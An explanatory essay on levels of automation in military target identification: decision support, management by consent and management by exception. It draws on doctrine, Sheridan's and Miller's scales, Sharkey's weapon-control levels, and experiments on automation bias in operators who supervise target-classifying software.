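# Levels of automation in human-machine targeting: decision support, management by consent and management by exception

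## What happens when a machine identifies targets and a person supervises it?

Automated target identification uses software to classify detected objects, for example as a tank or a tractor, or as a friendly or hostile aircraft. Armed forces feed the software drone video, radar tracks and other sensor data, and a human operator supervises its output. Depending on the system, the operator treats the output as advice, has to approve it before anything happens, or can only stop the machine before it acts. The operator works under rules set by a commander, who is usually a different person.

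### One vehicle, six steps

American doctrine divides the handling of a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint targeting manual of the US armed forces, lists each step's inputs and required outputs.

*Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026), which draws on an assignment with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine, describes an operator in the war in Ukraine with thirty live drone feeds on one screen. An alert flashes beside one feed because Avengers, the Ukrainian defence ministry's detection software, has picked out a probable vehicle in another crew's video. This is the find step, and doctrine calls the object an "emerging target" at this stage. Staff's options include discarding it, putting it on the no-strike list, passing it to planners for another day, and continuing to look.

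People fix the vehicle by turning sensors on it and confirming what it is and exactly where it stands. In Andreasen's account, a human reviews the alert, classifies the object and publishes it, with coordinates, time and imagery, to a shared layer in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield information system. The American manual calls for a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the chance to strike will last. Tracking then means keeping a sensor on the vehicle. If the trackers lose it, they probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

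People make the decisions in the fourth step, which is confusingly named "target". Staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how a force may fight. They estimate the harm to anyone nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval. In the engage step, the order goes to the crew that will fire, and checks on the vehicle's identity continue during the attack. In the assess step, sensors record what the weapon did, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second attack.

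In practice the steps overlap. When the aircraft that spots the vehicle also carries the weapon, *JP 3-60* accepts that find and fix may happen almost at once, with a much shorter approval process. For targets that planners chose days earlier, the steps mostly confirm those decisions. In Andreasen's scene, the local commander had delegated the authority to act before the alert appeared. The final call, meaning the last choice that can still change whether the force engages a target, may therefore fall to different people at different moments.

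Software now does much of the finding and suggests classifications that help with the fixing. Andreasen saw drone footage in which boxes and probable labels appeared on the crew's live display. Software is also used for the later, more administrative work. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, describes Israeli databases in which AI tracks and updates thousands of prospective targets, and mentions that the United States uses the Maven Smart System to manage and even automate its targeting workflows.

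### What the object is, whether the law allows an attack, and who orders it

Identifying an object, judging that a force may lawfully attack it, and ordering the attack are three separate acts, which people often conflate by speaking of a machine "choosing targets".

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides identification into three steps. The observer establishes whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, where possible, its intent, for instance from its course relative to friendly forces. A camera and a classifier can often determine the type. Allegiance is harder to determine where both armies drive the same vehicle models, and an image may not show intent at all.

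Even a complete and correct identification does not by itself determine whether an object is a military objective. Under the definition the US Air Force uses, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. The United States treats military equipment as meeting this test automatically. For most other objects, the answer depends on how they are used. A family home is not a military objective, but it can become one when the enemy installs a command post in it, and software that labels the building "house" is correct in both cases.

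The same manual gives a contrasting example, in which an armoured vehicle that the enemy uses in combat stands at a school. Nobody disputes that the vehicle is a military objective, but the commander must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the concrete military advantage of destroying it. This is the proportionality test, and choosing a different weapon may change the result. People can also gain protection with little change in appearance. A soldier who surrenders is protected from that moment, even though he or she is wearing the same uniform.

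The next step is the decision to order the attack. Rules of engagement can forbid an attack that the law would permit. A commander may also prefer to leave a lawful target alone, since a headquarters that is still transmitting can be more useful as a source of intelligence than it would be destroyed. The level of command that can give the order varies. The US Air Force advises delegating this authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the weapon crews, while *JP 3-60* refers certain targets with a high risk of collateral damage to the Secretary of Defense or the President. *JP 3-60* also rules out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" when civilians may die.

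Doctrine puts these acts in separate steps, but its wording sometimes blurs them. The US Air Force writes that the fix step "positively identifies an emerging target as worthy of engagement", which combines a judgment of worth with what should be a finding of fact. The same confusion arises when a screen labels an object "target" although the software has only recognised an armoured vehicle. An operator in a hurry could then easily assume that the other two questions have been answered.

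### Supervisory control

The operator in Andreasen's scene supervises a machine rather than flying the drone or searching the video frame by frame. Engineers call this supervisory control. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan define it as a process in which a person interacts intermittently with a computer connected to the thing under control, receiving feedback and giving commands. The machine keeps working between interventions. A driver who sets the cruise control and watches the road is doing a mild version of the same job.

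Air defence was early to make operators supervisors of machines. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer, traces the change from gun crews who looked and listened for aircraft and fired at whatever threatened them. In the 1950s, long-range bombers and expensive missiles made that approach unaffordable, so somebody had to choose the right unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker. Computers first pooled the data and later recommended which unit should fire. In the early 1980s, the Patriot missile system put part of the decision logic in the weapon itself. Operators went from fighting one threat at a time to managing resources against many.

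Armed forces have several reasons to want a machine to identify targets under human supervision, and the most obvious is the volume of sensor data. *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* (2025), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, gives its title figure for fixed-wing drones along the front. By August 2026 the ministry's detection software was analysing more than 100,000 drone streams a month, according to *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. The two counts may not cover the same drones, so they do not prove that the volume doubled, but watching every stream in either count would take a very large staff.

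The person supervising may also have little time to decide. A vehicle can drive under trees while a report about it is still travelling between headquarters, and an incoming missile leaves far less time. Recent campaigns have raised expectations of speed further. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. RUSI quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. At that rate, one person examining every target around the clock would have about 29 seconds per target for all the questions in the fourth step.

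The third attraction is that fewer people can cover more. Hawley and colleagues explain that automating part of the engagement decision lets each Patriot operator handle more threats. Software also does not get tired, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* credits Avengers with faster decisions and a lower risk of mistakes from fatigue.

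When a machine identifies targets, the person supervising it has different work, which is not always easier. Hawley and colleagues sort the usual problems into two groups: operators lose track of the situation, and their manual skills decay. Cummings and colleagues add that when a heavily automated system fails, people need time to diagnose the fault and take over. Too little automation also causes problems, including overload in routine tasks and inconsistent decisions.

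### Measuring the machine

An invented example helps explain the terms researchers use to measure supervised target identification. A drone films 100 vehicles, of which 20 are enemy armour, and software labels each one.

| | Machine's label: target | Machine's label: not a target |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy armour (20) | 16 hits | 4 misses |
| Other vehicles (80) | 8 false alarms | 72 correct rejections |

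A hit is a real target that the machine flags, a miss is one that it fails to flag, and a false alarm is a non-target that it flags. Reliability is the share of all identifications that are correct under stated conditions, here 16 plus 72 out of 100, or 88 percent. A reliability figure is incomplete without those conditions, because the same software may do much worse in fog or against vehicles under camouflage nets.

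The base rate, the share of examined objects that really are targets, strongly affects how often an alert is right. In this case it was 20 percent, and 16 of the 24 vehicles that the machine flagged were enemy armour, so two alerts in three were right. Suppose the same software, with the same error rates, examined 1,000 vehicles of which only 10 were enemy armour. It would flag 8 of the 10, but also about 99 of the other 990, because it wrongly flags one non-target in ten. Only about one alert in thirteen would be right. Reliability would still rise slightly, to 90 percent, although software that never flagged anything would be 99 percent reliable by the same measure.

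Published figures need careful reading because they can leave out false alarms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* reports that Avengers can identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and can detect a single unit in 2.2 seconds. The 70 percent is a hit rate. It implies that the software misses three items in ten, but it doesn't show how many alerts are false alarms triggered by other vehicles, such as farm trucks.

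### Measuring the person

The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the operator finds and corrects. In the first scene the machine made 12 errors. If the operator rejects five of the false alarms and spots one of the missed tanks, the catch rate is 6 out of 12, or 50 percent, and correct identifications rise from 88 to 94, assuming the operator changes none of the correct labels. An operator who also overturned three correct labels would finish with 91 correct identifications and the same catch rate. A good measure of performance therefore has to include the errors the operator adds as well as those the operator corrects.

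Workload is the attention and effort that a task demands of the operator in the time available. If the 100 vehicles pass in ten minutes, an operator who checks every label has six seconds for each. An operator who checks only the 24 alerts has 25 seconds for each, but does not examine the four missed tanks. According to Cummings and colleagues, people perform best at a moderate workload and worse when they have too little or too much to do. The best level is hard to predict. In one simulation that they cite, people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, and performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, even though nobody was steering by hand.

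Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Suppose one of the eight false alarms is an ambulance. The operator has to notice a boxy vehicle with people around it, understand that they are loading patients outside a clinic, and then expect the vehicle to pull out onto the road within minutes. An operator who has read only the label on the screen may have none of this awareness and will struggle to correct the label.

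Four errors of judgment recur in research on such systems. Two are forms of automation bias, in which a person relies on a machine's output, or on the lack of an alert, when the available evidence shows the machine to be wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. An operator who lets a tank pass in plain view because no alert sounded makes an error of omission. Accepting the label "target" on an ambulance whose red cross is visible is an error of commission.

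Complacency means checking an automated process less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, as when an operator sees fifty good labels in a row and starts to glance at only one in ten. A complacent operator may still be lucky and let no error through. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, in which the operator accepts a wrong output. An averse operator rejects a correct output in favour of their own wrong judgment, for example by insisting that a correctly labelled tank is a truck. The term does not cover an operator who rightly overrules the machine, as with the alert on the ambulance.

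## How are the levels defined, and where do the three roles sit?

Engineers usually use a ten-level scale, first meant for undersea vehicles, to describe how people and machines share authority. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control such vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, in jobs such as search and object recovery. Sheridan had come to the subject through space flight. As Hawley and colleagues explain, a signal between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, which makes real-time control hard, so Sheridan proposed leaving part of the control to the onboard computer.

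The scale describes how large that part is. The table condenses a version Sheridan published in 1992. The two columns on the right show where the three roles sit and what happens if the operator does nothing. They are not part of Sheridan's scale.

| Level | What the machine does | Role | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None, the operator works alone | No action |
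| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Decision support | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decision support | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decision support | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Management by consent | The proposal waits |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Management by exception | The machine acts when the time runs out |
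| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Management by exception | The action has happened and stands |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | None | The action stands, perhaps unnoticed |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator if it decides to | None | The action stands, perhaps unnoticed |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | None | The action stands, perhaps unnoticed |

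The steps between levels are uneven. Between levels 2 and 4, only the number of options changes, and the person still does everything else. Level 5 lets the machine execute, and level 6 reverses the default, so the machine acts unless the operator prevents it. From level 7 to level 9, the machine has the same freedom to act, and only its reporting changes. The numbers therefore only rank the levels, so a system at level 6 isn't twice as autonomous as one at level 3, and an average of several levels means very little.

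At levels 8 to 10, nobody supervises individual identifications. Someone presumably switched the machine on and may be able to switch it off, but that person has a commander's control rather than an operator's.

### Consent and exception in the cockpit

The terms "management by consent" and "management by exception" reached this field through aviation. In 1991 Charles Billings, who studied aircraft automation for NASA, described a range of ways pilots can control or manage an aircraft, from flying by hand to leaving it to operate autonomously. Both roles lie towards the automated end. Under management by consent, the automation works towards the goals the pilots have set, but needs their agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Billings's example was the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled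 it. Under management by exception, the automation performs everything the mission requires unless the pilot objects.

Billings saw management by consent as a way to keep pilots involved and aware of what the automation was about to do. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) also note in *Humanwashing*, a critique of loose talk about human oversight of AI, that consent requires the pilot's involvement, and hence some awareness.

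Management by exception is older than aircraft automation. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to writers on factory management, including Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports. An assistant would first review the reports and point out the especially good and bad departures from past averages. In the mid-1970s, engineers working on supervisory control adopted the idea and gave the assistant's job to a computer.

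The terms change somewhat in meaning when they are applied to targeting instead of flying. Billings's pilot consents to a whole phase of flight, so one approval of a descent covers many small control movements. A targeting operator could approve an attack on one vehicle, or approve in advance attacks on every hostile vehicle that the software finds in a valley during the next hour. Both are consent in Billings's sense. For any particular vehicle in that valley, though, the second arrangement is management by exception at best, because the machine will attack it unless somebody intervenes. The word "consent" is therefore informative only if we specify what the operator consents to. In the rest of this discussion, that is the individual engagement.

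An aircraft managed by exception follows a plan that the crew entered before or during the flight. A machine that identifies targets keeps flagging objects that nobody had in mind when they switched it on, and the operator has no equivalent plan to compare them with.

### What happens if the operator says nothing?

The three roles differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. Suppose the software labels a vehicle hostile while the operator is busy with another screen. With decision support, the label stays on the display and no attack follows, because nobody has made a decision. With management by consent, a prepared attack waits for approval, while with management by exception, the machine attacks without it.

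Engineers can run this test on a real system by disconnecting the operator's console. The result matters because an enemy may try to jam the link. When contact is lost, a consent system stops attacking, but an exception system continues unsupervised unless its designers have added a rule for lost contact.

A system that waits for consent can be dangerous when its operator fails to respond, because it will let an incoming missile through. When designers choose a role, they are in effect choosing which mistake will result if the operator is absent or overloaded.

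The test clearly separates management by exception from the other two roles. It separates decision support from management by consent less well, since neither leads to an attack when the operator is silent. When the operator says yes, the machine carries out its own proposal under consent, but under decision support the person still has to make and enter the decision.

On a screen, the difference between advice and consent can be as small as one menu selection. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had participants supervise four simulated drones that photographed soldiers. Each soldier had to be marked on the mission map as friendly, enemy or not a target. In the advice condition, participants saw a message such as "Stryker thinks this is an ENEMY", then picked a category from the menu and confirmed it. In the consent condition, the drone had already selected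 the category, and participants only had to confirm or change it. The two conditions are at levels 4 and 5 of the scale, but a participant who agreed with the drone would have done almost the same thing in both.

### A veto before the act and a report after it

Management by exception covers two different arrangements. At level 6 the machine gives notice before it acts, and the operator has a veto window, the time between the notice and the last moment when anyone can stop the action. At level 7 the machine gives notice after it acts, and the operator can only correct the result.

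People often use "veto" for both level 6 and level 7. In a further condition of the drone experiment, which Rebensky and colleagues call "veto", the drone marked the soldier's type by itself and the participant could review and change the mark later. They correctly place this condition at level 7, but the name suggests level 6. The confusion does little harm for a label on a map, because a participant who notices a minute later that the drone has marked a friendly soldier as an enemy can still correct the label.

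An operator can't undo a shot. If the machine fires and then informs the operator, the report may help prevent the next mistake, but the operator didn't make the final decision about the shot already fired. Findings from an experiment with correctable labels therefore don't apply directly to a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it, even when both systems are called management by exception.

Telling level 6 from level 7 requires knowing when the harm becomes unavoidable and whether the operator is notified before then. A wrong map label can be corrected safely until somebody relies on it, but once a gun crew has fired on it, the correction comes too late. A weapon can sometimes be stopped after launch. If a missile accepts an abort command in flight, an operator notified at launch can still veto the strike until the missile is too close to divert.

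### One system with several levels

A single number also doesn't show that a targeting system does several jobs. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, so a system has a profile of four levels.

The Ukrainian drone scene has a very uneven profile. (The levels that follow are estimates, because the wording of the scale fits actions better than it fits seeing.)

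- **Acquiring information:** low, about level 1. Human crews fly the drones and decide where the cameras point, although the video then reaches the operator automatically.
- **Analysing it:** high, about level 7. The software examines the video without asking anyone and draws attention to what it finds. A person then reviews the alert and classifies the object, so for the label itself the software only makes a suggestion, at level 4.
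- **Selecting a decision:** level 1. Staff and commanders decide whether to attack, and with what.
- **Carrying out the action:** level 1. A crew fires the weapon on a human order.

The labels "highly automated" and "under human control" are each accurate for part of this system. The profile also shows how automated the filtering is, which a label such as "decision support" hides. In the invented example of 100 vehicles, an operator who looks only at the alerts makes a decision about 24. The other 76 drop out unless the operator objects, and the operator gets no notice to prompt an objection. By the silence test, the filtering is at level 8, even though the system only advises on the vehicles it shows.

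In the Patriot missile system, the radar and computers do most of the searching, tracking and classifying, and the crew can choose how much of the engagement to automate. When operators switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode against a ballistic missile, the last stage moves from management by consent to management by exception, while the earlier stages change little. Hawley and colleagues call this "trading control", as opposed to sharing it, where person and computer control different aspects at the same time. They report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode, with operators monitoring, in both Gulf wars. They also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to misclassified tracks. Misclassification occurs at the analysis stage, so an operator who supervises only the firing will have trouble noticing it.

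Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant the model to guide design as well as describe automation. Hawley and colleagues report that the three argued for allowing active human participation even where full automation would in theory perform better. They also wanted designers to consider how reliable the automation is, how serious its failures would be, and how it affects workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Rebensky and colleagues cite related advice to use high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, and lower levels for decisions and actions where the stakes are high. Many targeting systems fit this pattern, but it safeguards the final decision only if the person making it can still question the analysis.

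### Delegation

Four stages are still rather coarse. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, treats automation as a supervisor handing work to a subordinate. In Miller's example of a business trip, an assistant told "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more autonomy than one given instructions about the website, the flight and the hire car. The assistant also has more autonomy if nobody has to approve the bookings, or if the spending limit without approval is $5,000 rather than $100.

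Miller turns these differences into separate scales. The level of abstraction describes how broad a task the supervisor hands over, and the level of aggregation describes how many resources come with it, and of what kind. The level of authority describes how freely the subordinate may decide, and it applies twice, once to the task and once to the resources. A full description of any delegation therefore has four parts. Miller distinguishes seven kinds of authority:

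| Authority | What the supervisor hands over | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The subordinate decides and acts without reporting | 10 |
| Inform | The subordinate decides and acts, and must report, but the supervisor cannot override | 7 |
| Override | The subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes | 6 |
| Approval | The subordinate plans, and acts only after the supervisor agrees | 5 |
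| Recommend | The subordinate suggests, and the supervisor decides what to do and who does it | 2 to 4 |
| Monitor | The supervisor plans, and the subordinate watches and offers criticism | No equivalent |
| None | Nothing | 1 |

"Monitor" has no equivalent on the ten-level scale because help there always begins with the machine offering options. Under monitor authority, an operator would first classify a vehicle alone, and the software would alert them only if its classification differed. The operator can therefore form a view before seeing the machine's output.

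The terms "inform" and "override" explicitly distinguish a later report from a veto. Miller remarks that "report" might be a better name for "inform", since there is little reason to give early notice to a supervisor who cannot intervene. Under override authority, the supervisor and subordinate may agree on a delay before the subordinate proceeds, but the definition doesn't require one. Miller also warns that a person with the right to override may not be able to use it in time, and that a sudden intervention may destabilize the system.

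The automation's authority can vary within a single mission. Miller breaks the task "overfly target" into getting a drone airborne, flying it to the target, photographing the target and a closing step. The automation might need approval to get the drone airborne, have full authority over the flight, and only recommend how to take the photographs. Authority can also vary by resource. The automation might be free to use a company's own drone but need approval to borrow one from the battalion.

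The scheme can express a rule for weapons that neither the ten levels nor the four stages capture well. Miller gives the example of standing rules of engagement that require a human to approve every weapon release. The machine then has at most approval authority for any task that involves releasing a weapon, however much freedom it has elsewhere. A commander could also limit resources, so that a machine with override authority against incoming missiles may fire only two interceptors without further permission. This would limit the damage from a run of bad decisions, though it would not improve any single decision.

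### In, on and out of the loop

In public debate about weapons, people instead describe a human as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of in-the-loop weapons as robots that can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". A human on the loop oversees the machine and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no human input. The phrase also appears in US nuclear policy, which, DiNapoli notes, prohibits agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

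The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" have no separate category for decision support. The most obvious mapping puts management by consent in the loop, management by exception on the loop, and levels 8 to 10 out of the loop. But an operator who studies a list of possible targets and plans an attack is in the loop, and so is one who presses "approve" on a finished plan. "On the loop" is similarly broad. It covers systems that let the operator veto a shot beforehand and, on a loose reading, systems that report the shot afterwards.

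Definitions also differ on how much of the process the human has to take part in. The Human Rights Watch definition of "human in the loop" requires only a human command to use force. *Principles into Practice*, a document on military AI, requires human input at every stage, as when a pilot uses AI to identify a target and explicitly authorises each step. Patriot in semi-automatic mode meets the first definition but probably not the second, because nobody authorises each classification. *Principles into Practice* also adds a fourth position, "over the loop", for someone with strategic oversight but no detailed control, which sounds more like the commander than the operator.

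"Out of the loop" is confusing because it has two meanings. In weapons policy, it means that no human controls the attack. Automation researchers use it for an operator who no longer knows what is going on, whatever formal powers he or she has. Wilson and colleagues explain the difference by separating a control loop, which carries instructions, from an information loop, which keeps a person aware. An operator can be in one without being in the other. Someone who approves every strike after a glance at the word "target" is in the control loop but barely in the information loop. An analyst who watches the full video but has no power to stop anything is in the information loop but not the control loop.

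Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that "loop" is the wrong picture for AI decision systems. Sheridan's early diagrams showed a loop in which information came back from a robot's sensors and instructions went out to its motors. They argue that a system that only produces a decision has no such return path. Their point applies well to software that labels vehicles, since the label goes to other people and may never come back to the software. It applies less well to the kill chain as a whole, which ends with sensors checking what the weapon did.

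### Sharkey's five levels

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey adapted the research on supervisory control to weapons. His *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) sets out five levels, with the most human control at the top.

| Sharkey's level | Arrangement | Nearest of the ten levels | Usual loop phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | In |
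| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | 2 to 3 | In |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve the attack | 5 | In |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto | 6 | On |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | 7 to 10 | Out |

This list has no separate step for acting first and reporting afterwards, which suits weapons better than the original does, since the action is firing. But it leaves a gap between Sharkey's levels 2 and 3, where a program recommends a single target and a person then attacks it by other means.

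Sharkey's top level requires the soldier to deliberate, which Sheridan's scale does not measure. A soldier who fires on a snap judgment, with no computer involved, is at Sheridan's level 1 because the machine does nothing, but does not meet Sharkey's requirement. In one of Sharkey's examples, an observer takes a man firing a rifle for a hostile fighter, though a quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. Sharkey therefore grades the quality of human judgment as well as the division of authority, and a system can score well on one and badly on the other.

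Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's list to propose rules on which level the law should require for different uses of a weapon. At their fourth level, the program selects and engages targets under a human supervisor who can override its choices and abort the attack. They don't mention a waiting period before the attack. A weapon that fires at once and accepts an abort command in flight would meet their description but not Sharkey's.

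### Do numbered levels help designers?

Some experts on the scales are wary of them. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings, who has written with Sheridan on supervisory control, called levels of automation "a very frustrating topic" for her students, who hear that there is a level five and set out to design a level-five system. She said that most people, unlike specialists, do not understand that a level belongs to a function or task, and that one mission will involve several levels, which may change with the phase of flight.

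Cummings suggested starting from the kind of thinking a task demands. Given good sensors, engineers can often automate basic skills fairly easily. Rule-based tasks are harder, knowledge-based tasks are harder still, and tasks that need expertise under great uncertainty are the hardest. In targeting, this approach would distinguish keeping a camera on a moving vehicle from judging why the vehicle has stopped beside a clinic. Readers cannot tell from a level number which of these tasks the machine has taken over.

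Dekker and Woods, who studied air traffic controllers, also criticize the list for leaving open when a supervisor should intervene and when to back off again. They distinguish an anomaly, something unusual in the process, from an exception, a judgment that whoever is handling the situation is not handling it well. A strange radar track is an anomaly. It becomes an exception when the operator concludes that the machine is about to treat it wrongly. Knowing that the system is at "level 6" doesn't help the operator reach that conclusion.

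The levels may also not predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models of levels based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems. They say this results in a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and what people see in real life. They want research to move from artificial tasks towards the problems designers face in real operating environments.

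Defenders of the scales answer that the earlier approach was worse. According to the abstract of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers had traditionally assigned each task either to the person or to the machine. Intermediate levels offered a way to keep operators involved, and the paper's experiment tested whether they improved performance and situation awareness. Without agreed levels, it would have been hard to describe the conditions that the experiment compared. According to Hawley and colleagues, Sheridan similarly complained that laymen see automation as all or nothing, although nearly all automated systems leave some functions to people. Miller claims less for the levels, calling them a convenient way to divide up a huge range of possible relationships.

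The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the defence is of the scale as a way to describe systems, while most of the criticism is of its use in design and prediction. The scale is good at recording who has authority over a stated action, and the four-stage model already meets part of Cummings's objection by giving each function its own level. But neither can serve as a specification, because a contract that calls for "a level 5 targeting system" doesn't specify which action needs approval, what the operator sees before approving it, how long a proposal stays valid while the vehicle moves, or what the machine does when the link fails.

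## When the machine only advises, does the person still decide?

Under decision support, the operator makes and enters every decision, so formally the person always decides. But an operator who enters whatever the software suggests has the same formal role as one who examines each case from scratch. Researchers tell the two apart by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

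### Showing the evidence or giving the answer

Software can provide two kinds of decision support. Information support collects and organises evidence. For example, it might show an operator a boxy vehicle's speed, its route over the past hour, a thermal image and an enlarged view of the markings on its roof. A recommendation supplies the answer, such as "enemy" or "attack".

Errors in the displayed data can be easier to notice than errors in a recommendation. If the software wrongly displays a parked ambulance's speed as 50 kilometres an hour, an operator who can also see a red cross and people carrying stretchers will probably notice that the speed doesn't fit. If the software displays only "enemy", the operator has nothing beside the label to compare it with, and has to go back to the video and identify the vehicle again. Doing that every time would use up most of the time that the recommendation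 was meant to save.

Whether an output is information or a recommendation depends on who receives it. The label "enemy armour" is a complete answer for an analyst whose job is to classify vehicles, but it is only one of several pieces of information for a commander who must still settle legal and tactical questions before deciding whether to attack. A recommendation that one person accepts can therefore become the next person's evidence, often without the reasons for it.

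### What happens when the support is wrong?

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave some participants in an aircraft-identification task status information about the aircraft, some a recommendation, and some both. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information.

One explanation is that people given status information reason from the state of the aircraft to a response, whereas checking a recommendation requires them to work backwards from the proposed response to the facts that would justify it. Under time pressure, many people will probably skip this step. The designers of a later US Navy decision aid reasoned that an officer would want a mental list of reasons for engaging an aircraft before giving the order, and concluded that the officer had to be able to verify any action the system recommended.

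*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) examined how much the machine's reliability matters. In a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation, 18 participants used incoming information about targets to decide on engagements. The software gave them one form of information support and three forms of decision support, which differed in how far they narrowed the choice. The software was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

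When the software was right, participants decided faster than they did by hand. At 80 percent reliability, its errors reduced their accuracy more under all three forms of decision support than under information support. At 60 percent, information support lost this advantage, and errors in either kind of support reduced accuracy. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee fully reliable recommendations to provide information support or other tools that let people inspect the raw data.

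The result at 60 percent is a useful warning, although a sample of 18 people is too small to settle where the advantage ends. Information support also comes from a machine. An operator who reasons perfectly from wrong evidence will still reach a wrong conclusion, so organising the evidence helps only if most of it is correct or the operator can check the data behind it.

### An experiment with 9,000 adults

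*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a later and much larger test of recommendations, surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. The samples in China and Russia represented only urban adults.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds to identify a partly obscured aircraft. In the most difficult rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

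In each round, the participant first identified the aircraft alone. An adviser, presented as a member of the team, then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In a control condition, the participant received no advice and could not revise the first answer.

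The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. An adviser with extensive testing was therefore no more accurate than one still in training, and both were right about half the time. The machine was far less accurate than any an army would knowingly buy, but this gave the researchers many wrong recommendations to study. Because the advice did not depend on the aircraft, any effect it had on the final answer is also easy to see.

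Participants changed their first answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. Random advice about a choice between two answers contradicts the first answer about half the time, and people have little reason to change an answer when the adviser agrees with them. If participants changed their answer only when the advice contradicted it, they did so in about 46 percent of disagreements.

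Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied which people change their answers after receiving advice. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. When the advice came from an algorithm, their model predicted that people at the bottom of the index would change their answer 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people further up the index and fell to 16 percent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. On this reading, complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those with the most knowledge trust it about the right amount.

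However, the curve shows only how often people changed their answers, and a participant who drops a wrong answer for a correct recommendation has used the adviser well. The fall from 25 to 16 percent could therefore reflect better judgment or just more stubbornness. Another result favours better judgment, at least for participants who had done badly in practice. Among their changes that affected accuracy, the share that corrected an error rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

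Participants who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer on an algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. The best performers also paid more attention to how the adviser was described, changing their answer about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16 percent for one still in testing. The weakest performers responded to both at much the same rate. Advice from a well-tested human analyst changed people's answers about 24 percent of the time, whatever their practice score.

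Participants' general attitude to AI had a similar effect. Those with below-average trust in AI took little notice of how much the algorithm had been tested, while those with above-average trust changed their answers substantially more often for the tested version.

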